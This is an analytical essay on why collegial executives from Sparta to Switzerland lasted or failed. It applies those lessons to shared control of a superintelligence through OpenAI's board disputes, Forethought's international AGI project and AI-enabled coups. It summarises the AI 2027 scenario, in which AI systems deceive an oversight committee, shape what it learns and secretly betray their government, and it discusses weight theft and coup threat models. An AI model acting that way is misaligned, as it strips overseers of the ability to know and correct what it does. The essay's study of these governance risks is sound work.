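In Argentina and Chile, each member of the junta commanded his own armed service, and nobody seized his colleagues' shares of power by force. The Roman triumvirs had separate armies too, but two of the three lost their shares. One likely reason for the difference is that Lepidus's legions could serve Octavian just as well, whereas an army general cannot easily take over a navy. When Chile's junta dismissed the head of the air force, another air force officer took his seat on the junta.

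### Outsiders who could punish a member

All four long-lived executives had someone outside them who could punish a member. The best evidence is from Switzerland, where parliament removed Christoph Blocher, a popular party leader, in a single morning without a crisis.

A strong leader may even have reason to accept such a check. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader who has won power is tempted not to repay the people who helped him. In his model, a leader can therefore recruit only limited support if no third party can judge him. Sparta's monthly oaths were roughly this kind of bargain, since the ephors promised to protect a king who kept the law.

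The Soviet Central Committee had the legal power to dismiss Stalin, but his staff influenced who sat on it. An outside body is little use as a check if the person it should restrain can choose its members. Chile's junta survived for years without such a body because its members could refuse to sign one another's laws.

The severity of the penalty also matters. A Swiss councillor who loses an election loses only a job, while Caesar may have expected a trial if he gave up his army. Mild penalties are easier to impose and less likely to make a member fight, although they may not deter someone who hopes to rule a country.

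### Short terms and appointments

Short terms explain less about why these executives lasted than people often assume. Rome replaced its consuls every year and San Marino replaces its captains every six months, but Spartan kings served for life. Swiss councillors stay for more than ten years on average, and only the presidency changes hands annually. Yugoslavia's collective presidency also rotated its chair every year, but a dispute over the 1991 rotation left the country without a head of state.

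A short term keeps a member from building a following in office, but it doesn't stop someone outside the executive from ruling. San Marino's Fascists kept power for twenty years even as the captains regent changed. Term limits also work only if someone enforces them. Roman voters ignored the limits on the consulship to re-elect Marius, and China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit when Xi Jinping wanted to stay in office.

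Control of appointments explains more of the failures. Stalin, Galerius and Milošević all gained power by influencing who filled the other seats or who chose the people in them. Members of the four lasting executives normally owed their seats to birth, voters or parliament, not to a colleague.

But appointing people does not guarantee their loyalty. In 1964, men Khrushchev had promoted removed him from power. Keeping appointments away from individual members is not enough either, since the Councils elected the members of the Directory and it still collapsed. Diocletian is also hard to fit to this pattern, because he appointed all his colleagues and they kept the peace until he retired.

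### Does the number of members matter?

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin concluded from an early version of their coalition model that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The table gives little evidence that trios last longer. Three of the four long-lived executives had two members and the fourth has seven, while the three trios lasted between five weeks and ten years.

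A trio is not safe even when each ruler has exactly a third of the power. If an attacker's chance of winning follows the squared formula already applied to the triumvirs, two rulers together beat the third 80 per cent of the time and then fight each other on even terms. Each ally therefore has a 40 per cent chance of ruling alone, which is better than the third of the benefits each would receive in peace.

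Polborn and Polborn also find that one member can draw another into a war he does not want. For example, three rulers might have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, with the exponent in the formula raised from 2 to 8 so that the stronger side nearly always wins. The weakest gets a quarter of the benefits in peace and would refuse to plot against the strongest. But if the middle one attacks the strongest, the weakest has a 9 per cent chance of becoming sole ruler if he joins the attack and a 3 per cent chance if he waits. He therefore joins, and the middle one becomes sole ruler about 85 per cent of the time. The original coalition model leaves out this danger, because in it none of the three can start a fight without a willing partner.

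Polborn and Polborn cite the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death as an example of such a struggle, because Stalin changed partners several times and some rivals stood aside while he removed others. Their model describes the sequence well, but it treats each person's strength as fixed, while Stalin's strength grew with every round of appointments.

### Why pairs lasted in Sparta and Rome

Two armed partners should be even less stable than three. Polborn and Polborn show that one of the pair almost always gains by attacking the other. The stronger partner gains if extra strength gives a more than proportional advantage in battle, and the weaker gains if the advantage is less than proportional.

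Yet the gain from attacking can be small. Suppose two kings have strengths of 5 and 4, and each king's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of his strength. The stronger king gets 56 per cent of the benefits in peace but has a 61 per cent chance of winning a war and taking everything, so he attacks. If outsiders would punish the winner 10 per cent of the time and leave him with nothing, attacking would give him an average of 55 per cent of the benefits, and he would prefer peace. If he were certain to win, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 44 per cent to deter him.

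Peace can be worthwhile even if outsiders would not punish the winner, because a destructive war reduces what he can gain. A cautious ruler might also prefer a certain 45 per cent of the spoils to a 60 per cent chance of getting all of them.

Sparta and Rome also limited what a winner could take. A Spartan king who got rid of his colleague normally had to accept another man from the same rival house. A consul who overpowered his colleague would have held the office alone for only the months left in their term. Soldiers in both states were citizens and might refuse to fight for a king's or consul's private ambition. In the model, the winner keeps everything and can always use his strength.

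Both arrangements failed after these limits weakened. Cleomenes III killed the ephors and put his own brother on the second throne. Roman generals gained commands that lasted for years and armies that would follow them into Italy, which made victory worth far more than one year as consul.

### Deadlock as an excuse

Deadlock and usurpation, the two main ways a collegial executive fails, are connected because a deadlock gives a usurper a reason that other people may accept. Uruguay's president and council really were blocking each other when Gabriel Terra dissolved the council in 1933. In other cases the excuse was weaker. The Directory could decide by majority, but Sieyès could not change the constitution quickly, so he looked for a general. When Yugoslavia's presidency voted against emergency measures in March 1991, its chairman treated the defeat as paralysis and resigned.

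Seizing power takes soldiers as well as an excuse. Uruguay's second council was slow for years, which could have served as an excuse, but no separate president commanded the army. Voters eventually replaced the council lawfully, so collegial government failed without breaking the constitutional order.

Rome's six-month dictatorship and the Swiss president's power to act alone in an emergency are other lawful remedies. Both remove the excuse for a takeover without giving one person permanent power, provided their limits hold, as Rome's did until Sulla's time.

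An attempt to take over a collegial executive can also deadlock it. Milošević gained control of four of the eight seats in Yugoslavia's presidency, which was enough to block decisions but not to make them.

### When blocking a decision does good

People use the word deadlock for very different situations. In 506 BC Demaratus left the army at Eleusis and helped to stop his colleague's private war. In 1988 the other Chilean commanders reportedly refused Pinochet emergency powers on the night he lost the popular vote. In each case only the man who wanted the decision needed it, so blocking it protected people and was not strictly deadlock.

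In March 1991, Yugoslavia's presidency refused to authorise force, which left matters roughly as they were. But in May it failed to confirm its next chairman, leaving the army without a lawful commander.

The outcome when a council fails to decide therefore matters as much as its voting rule. A council can require broad agreement to start a war or suspend the law, but let the next chairman take office automatically. Switzerland's emergency ordinances follow the same principle by expiring automatically.

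Prudent consultation is harder to distinguish from harmful delay when conditions are changing. Uruguay's second council often made economic decisions too late, although each delay may have looked like prudent consultation. Agreement can also be harmful, as when the members of the Chilean junta readily agreed on repression.

### When a council can restrain its strongest member

Weekly council meetings are a safeguard only if the members can act against a colleague who ignores them. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by Boix and Svolik, develops this argument for a ruler who shares power with weaker allies. Its model therefore fits a council of equals less well than one in which a member is already more powerful than the rest.

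Suppose a government needs supporters who hold 60 per cent of the power in a country. A ruler who holds 20 per cent himself needs allies who hold another 40, and allies with half of that power must desert to bring him down. If his own share rises to 35 per cent, he needs allies who hold only 25, and allies with four-fifths of that power must desert. Each remaining ally then has less hope that a rebellion will succeed.

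In the model, a council gives the ruler's allies information. Without one, only the ruler knows how much money and how many posts there are to share. When he announces a bad year, the allies cannot tell whether he is lying, so they have to threaten rebellion even if he is honest. Regular meetings and accounts let them threaten rebellion only when he cheats. Power-sharing then becomes more valuable to the ruler as well, because he no longer risks his office in every crisis.

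The next table uses invented numbers to compare this benefit with the threat of rebellion. There are benefits to share in 80 per cent of years, and the ruler has promised his allies 40 per cent of those benefits. The figures show how highly he must value next year's benefits relative to this year's to keep his promise.

| Chance that a rebellion would succeed | Without a council | With a council |
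|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 20% | 83% | 81% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the council makes the promise a little easier to keep, but the credibility of the threat matters much more. If the allies have no chance of success, any ruler who cares less about next year than about this one has a reason to cheat.

The Soviet evidence fits this argument. The Politburo's formal rules stayed essentially the same after the purges of the 1930s, but Stalin now decided who attended and what they discussed. As his health declined, a group of his subordinates worked as a committee without him, meeting 39 times in 1950, 38 times in 1951 and 42 times in 1952. The group had regular procedures and a clear membership, which Boix and Svolik regard as a foundation for the collective leadership that followed his death.

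Boix and Svolik disagree with explanations, including Myerson's, that emphasise shared expectations about when to resist. They think the actual distribution of power matters more because the stakes in a rebellion are so high. But expectations and power seem hard to separate in light of the Roman consuls, since a consul was powerful partly because people generally expected his colleague to obey his veto.

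Giving allies enough power to resist a ruler can also make them more dangerous to him. Paine includes this "threat-enhancing effect" in a model in which sharing power does not always solve the problem of broken promises. Zbiri's command of the army had this effect in Algeria. Political parties may offer a less violent safeguard. In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) argues that parties and elections can make a dictator's promise to his supporters more believable, which gives them less reason to join a conspiracy.

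### Measuring collegial government in democracies

Elected governments are also collegial to different degrees. Lijphart (2012) used the familiar contrast between a parliamentary cabinet that decides as a whole and a president who can ignore the cabinet's advice. This contrast doesn't capture differences between prime ministers.

In *Personalized and Collegial Governments*, Ben Shimol, Hazan and Rahat (2023) proposed measuring factors such as the chief executive's power over ministers and control over who sits in the cabinet. Their later chapter, *Collegial versus personal cabinets and governments*, examines the cabinet both on its own and in its relations with parliament, elections, the bureaucracy and parties. They found that looking only inside the cabinet is not enough to judge how personal a government is.

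That result fits the historical cases. Switzerland's seven councillors and the French Directory's five members both decided by majority, so counting votes inside the two executives would not reveal that their relations with parliament were completely different.

A companion study, *Collegial versus personal political parties* (2024), found that parties tend to be less personal in older and freer democracies. The correlations are moderate and do not show which came first. Collegial parties may protect democracy, or a secure democracy may allow parties to do without a dominant leader.

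A collegial government can be fairly well coordinated. SGI's *Coordination*, part of an international comparison of governments, ranks Switzerland 12th, in the upper middle of its sample, although the country has no prime minister. This is only one country, and formal consultation between departments may explain much of its ranking.

### Why the cases are weak evidence

Famous failures are probably overrepresented in the table. Historians have written a great deal about the fall of the Directory because Bonaparte came next, but less about councils that governed quietly and then gave way to another system. The table also leaves out the collegial governments of the Swiss cantons and the three-member presidency of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Sparta may create the opposite bias, making shared rule look more stable than it was, because almost no evidence about relations between its kings survives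 for long periods of its several centuries.

Collegial executives also tend to appear in places that already have serious conflicts. *Safeguarding Democracy* notes that countries recovering from violence and other deeply divided societies have adopted power-sharing most often. If their governments fail more often than others, the divisions may be the cause. Switzerland, by contrast, had an advantage after its short civil war because it could build a council on strong cantons and an assertive parliament.

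The eighteen cases are not independent. Uruguay copied Switzerland, the Swiss drew on revolutionary France, and the French borrowed a Roman title. Three of the cases are Soviet, and China's Communists adopted much of the Soviet party structure. With only four long-lived cases, several explanations fit equally well. All four had an outside enforcer, their members normally did not choose one another, and no member controlled the armed forces for most of the time. The table cannot show which of these mattered most, or whether each helped only in combination with the others.

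One-person governments fall too. Mexico had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, or about one every nine months, while Uruguay's councils lasted fourteen and fifteen years. But when a Mexican president fell, another took over the same office, whereas the fall of a council usually ended collegial government. A fair test would compare how long each form of government lasted and how much harm its failures caused, in countries with similar armies, parties and wars.

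## Shared command of a superintelligence

Members of collegial executives from Sparta to Switzerland gave their orders to other people, whereas the joint commanders of an obedient superintelligence would give theirs to a machine. Nobody has done this yet, so the evidence is indirect and comes from a long dispute inside OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), a detailed plan for an international project, and a work of fiction about a committee.

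### The founders' quarrel at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A few weeks before its announcement, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Elon Musk a plan for the board. Musk, Altman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever would sit on it and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed to set up a for-profit company. This reopened the question of control. OpenAI (2024) published an email from that September in which Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board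 to grow to twelve or perhaps sixteen members, and with sixteen he would have a quarter of the votes.

The rules Musk proposed did not guarantee that the board would grow. A new director could join only if all but one of the directors agreed, so on a board of seven, any two could keep a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. The others could not have removed his appointees, because removals needed the same near-unanimity. Musk may well have intended to let the board grow, since he also wrote that boards of sensible people almost never split over a decisive vote.

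On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most or all of the work people do. They reminded him that OpenAI wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and said it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk replied within ten minutes that the discussions were over, and left the board the following February.

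OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection is hardly neutral. But Musk wrote down the voting rules himself, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes both the company's selection and emails released through the lawsuit.

Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the co-founders asked what would happen to this control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Musk instead told the court that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported.

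### A board that could not keep its chief executive out

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

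Altman was back five days later, after the employees protested. Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

OpenAI's board was an outside enforcer of the rules, with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It used that power but failed because the staff sided against it, and OpenAI was worth little without them. Lepidus lost his share of the Roman world in much the same way, when his soldiers preferred Octavian and so, like OpenAI's staff, decided the outcome by choosing whom to work for.

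If AI systems had been doing the employees' work, a threat to walk out would have mattered much less. Altman's future would have depended on whether the systems obeyed him or the board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the company had AGI.

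The courts have not settled who should control OpenAI. Musk, who had given it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours, that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), and Musk said he would appeal. A court is a weak check on a technology that changes every few months if it takes years to hear a complaint and then dismisses it for coming too late.

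### Who can pass what in Forethought's plan

A company's board can at least appeal to the state, but governments running the project would have to restrain one another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes how they might do this. The author presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the details are precise enough to check.

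The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of the most advanced AI outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

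Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obeyed the ban, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model or changing the basic instructions it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

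The plan's draft treaty leaves out the founders' separate vote. The table shows how much difference this makes, assuming every share carries a vote.

| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Ordinary decision | Major decision, plan | Major decision, draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
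| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| United States and five founders with average shares | 61% | 6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| United States and non-founders with 15% | 67% | 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The United States can block any decision and pass ordinary business alone. Any four founders can stop a major decision under the plan. The draft treaty would let the United States pass one over their objections if it won enough support from countries that had bought shares. The founders' vote is therefore the smaller founders' main protection.

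Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the plan does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If they do not, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself once non-voters held 22 per cent of the shares, because its 52 per cent would be two-thirds of the remaining 78. The project would also sell 23 per cent of the shares in stages. Before the first sale, the United States would own 52 of the 77 shares that had owners, or 67.5 per cent.

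The draft treaty also classes amendments and enforcement as major decisions, so the United States could veto any action against itself for breaking the treaty. Making decisions difficult usually protects weaker members, but here it would protect a member that breaks the treaty. Neither the plan nor the treaty specifies who appoints the project's director or head of security. If those are ordinary decisions, the strongest member would fill both posts.

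With such unequal votes, the project would be closer to Diocletian's arrangement, in which three emperors deferred to a fourth, than to a strictly collegial executive. Forethought answers that the United States would not join on worse terms, and that the likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes. The other founders would have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and could refuse to supply them. Even a weak check would be an improvement over a purely American project. But a country that had given up its own AI programme and sent its chips abroad would have less bargaining power later.

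The arrangement is supposed to be temporary. The members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But if the United States were satisfied with its 52 per cent, it would have little reason to hurry, and no outsider could make it negotiate. The triumvirs all stayed in office after their legal term ran out in 38 BC.

### Switches and split keys

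The plan adds physical safeguards to its voting rules. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches, so they could shut the data centres down if the Americans tried to take them over.

If each founder can use the switches alone, each has a very strong collegial veto, and New Zealand could stop the whole project. This veto is useful against a takeover, but a founder could also use it for blackmail, particularly once hospitals and power grids depend on the machine. The veto is also vulnerable to force, since American soldiers could disconnect a switch in an American data centre.

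The other device protects the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them.

Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to split a secret key among several people so that a set number of them must combine their parts to recover it. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines in every direction pass through it, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of six, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders who pooled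 their points would still learn nothing about the key.

The United States can veto any vote, but any six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it and run the system in their own data centres. Forethought designed the split to guard against an American defection, but it doesn't prevent the other founders from defecting together.

Splitting the key also protects only a stored copy, because the system has to unlock its weights to run. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario from April 2025, Chinese spies steal an American model in small pieces from the servers that are running it, with help from someone who has an administrator's password. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible" to its proposal.

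### The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

Most of AI 2027 is about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In October 2027 the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to supervise OpenBrain. Researchers tell the committee that the company's best system, Agent-4, may be deceiving them. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everybody. In the other, two members change their minds, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and people survive.

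In the first ending, the committee keeps meeting and its members still vote as equals, but Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, chooses what they learn. It knows what kind of evidence would make them stop it and ensures that none appears. Swiss councillors had a milder version of this problem when a finance minister told them too little about a failing bank.

In the second ending the researchers build safer systems that obey people, and the members have to decide which people. Some of them imagine taking over the world. They hold back partly from conscience and partly because they fear that allies would betray them. It also helps that the safer system reasons in plain English, so a secret loyalty would be hard to hide. The committee, which now has between ten and twenty members, including the President, adopts several rules:

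- Changes to the Spec, the written document that sets out how the AI should behave, need the approval of the full committee.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank those of any single leader.
- Every member can read the records of everything that anybody asks the AI to do.
- The AI should refuse to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.

In the scenario's 2028 election, the members support different candidates, and the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Because the records are shared, nobody can consult it in secret, so the members agree to give both parties the same help. They do so partly out of idealism and partly because they fear somebody would talk to the press. In Boix and Svolik's model, too, a council is valuable because it lets members see what the others are doing.

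Changing the Spec takes the whole committee, but giving an order apparently takes only a majority. Six members out of ten could therefore order the AI to act against the other four, much as three French directors used the army against the other two in 1797. A rule in the Spec against such orders would help, since the majority could not repeal it alone.

AI 2027 presents the committee as unlikely to last. The public would eventually realise how much power the committee had, and its members would have to give up that power or use the AI to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of their colleagues. A split committee would be safer for everyone else, because neither side could use the AI against Congress. The scenario is invented, so it can show that an outcome is conceivable but not how likely it is.

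### Rulers who no longer need supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. This spreads power through society. AI systems that were loyal to one person and could do all these jobs would remove that check, though only gradually, as governments and armies came to rely on them.

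History gives the first part of the argument mixed support. Soldiers pressed the triumvirs to make peace in 43 and 40 BC, but Sulla's troops followed him into Rome. An army can cause shared rule to fail, for example by marching on the capital to win farmland, a motive a machine would not have.

The larger difference is that the winner could be harder to remove. Khrushchev's own appointees removed him in 1964, seven years after he had beaten his rivals. A ruler whose machines always obeyed him would not face that risk, and could replace the allies who had helped him. Potential accomplices can foresee this, and it may be their best reason to refuse to help, just as the weakest member in the coalition model refuses to join a stronger one.

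### A machine that obeys only joint orders

A superintelligence might be built so that it could not obey one principal alone, whereas a Roman legion could always decide to follow one general. If that worked, it would reproduce the main safeguard of the collegial executives that lasted, which was that no member had soldiers of his own.

The designers would have to choose how many principals must agree. Suppose there are seven principals, and each is ill, travelling or otherwise out of reach 5 per cent of the time.

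| Agreement needed | Accomplices a plotter needs | Members needed to block an order | Enough members within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 6 | 1 | 70% |
| Five | 4 | 3 | 99.6% |
| Four | 3 | 4 | 99.98% |

Requiring unanimity is the safest rule against a plot, but a single death could then leave the machine without a commander. A lower threshold would let plotters succeed with fewer accomplices. The designers would also have to decide what the machine does when the members disagree. If it continues with its last instructions, a minority can keep a bad policy going by blocking any change, and if it stops, a minority can threaten to halt it.

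If two-thirds of the current members can expel the rest, successive expulsions could reduce nine rulers to two. Six of the nine expel three, four of the remaining six expel two, three of those four expel one, and two of the last three expel the third. Each vote is valid, and the machine obeys only joint orders throughout. Stalin also won every round by a vote. If every decision instead requires six votes, however many members remain, the expulsions stop at six because each remaining member has a veto. Those six must then agree on everything until they fill the empty seats.

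In the AI 2027 scenario, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Both sides gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only this system, and they do so at the same pace so that neither can gain by cheating partway through. But the published treaty is a decoy. The Chinese AI has secretly betrayed its government, which can't detect this because it relies on that AI to check the terms.

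### Who trains the next machine

A rule that the AI must obey only joint orders is no more reliable than the people who train the AI, test it and install its updates, so the principals would have to trust them. AI 2027 explains that a company can write down how its AI should behave and train it accordingly, but cannot confirm that the training worked, only that the AI seems to be complying so far.

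That role resembles the power of appointment, which Stalin used to fill the party with people who owed him their posts. AI 2027 similarly compares an AI that secretly obeys the chief executive to a staff hired for loyalty, though the AI could be more consistently loyal than any person. Control could also reinforce itself, as it did in the party, because each AI system helps to build its successor, so whoever controls today's system can influence whom the next one obeys. Stalin needed about eight years of appointments, whereas in the scenario Agent-5 replaces Agent-4 after roughly two months, and Agent-4 has designed it to serve Agent-4.

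One advantage of AI over human subordinates is that several teams can examine the same system and its training data for hidden loyalties. Stalin's colleagues could not inspect a provincial secretary in this way. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends such audits, along with security that even senior executives cannot get around. It also suggests that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. But an audit helps only if the principals choose auditors separately and can understand the results. If they all rely on one company, or on the AI itself, they are in the same position as the Chinese government in the scenario.

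An outside enforcer faces the same difficulty. The Swiss parliament could remove Christoph Blocher because everyone in the government accepted the vote. A court or parliament could remove a principal only if the machine stopped obeying that person when it received the decision. Whoever maintained the machine could disable this behavior even if the designers had built it in.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

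The rules would be easiest to agree on while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to support strong protections now, since any of them might be the victim. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some agreements to share power may be possible only before it is clear who will come out ahead.

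Two rivals who would share power while their chances are even might refuse once one of them pulls ahead. Suppose each values sole control at 100, an equal share at 90 and defeat at 0. The share is worth nearly as much as the whole because half of an enormous prize buys almost everything either of them wants. With even chances, competing is worth 50 to each, so both prefer to share. Once one of them is more than 90 per cent likely to win, that side would rather compete. If they value an equal share at only 50, the leader would rather compete as soon as it has any advantage. The argument for sharing is therefore strongest when the rivals are cautious or fairly easy to satisfy, and people who compete for supreme power may not be either.

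An early agreement to share power also has to hold once one party pulls ahead. Octavian, for example, took Antony's ships and never sent the soldiers he had promised in return. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over control years before anyone had AGI, which should have been a good time to agree to share it. By Altman's account, Musk promised to give up control later but refused to put the promise in a contract.
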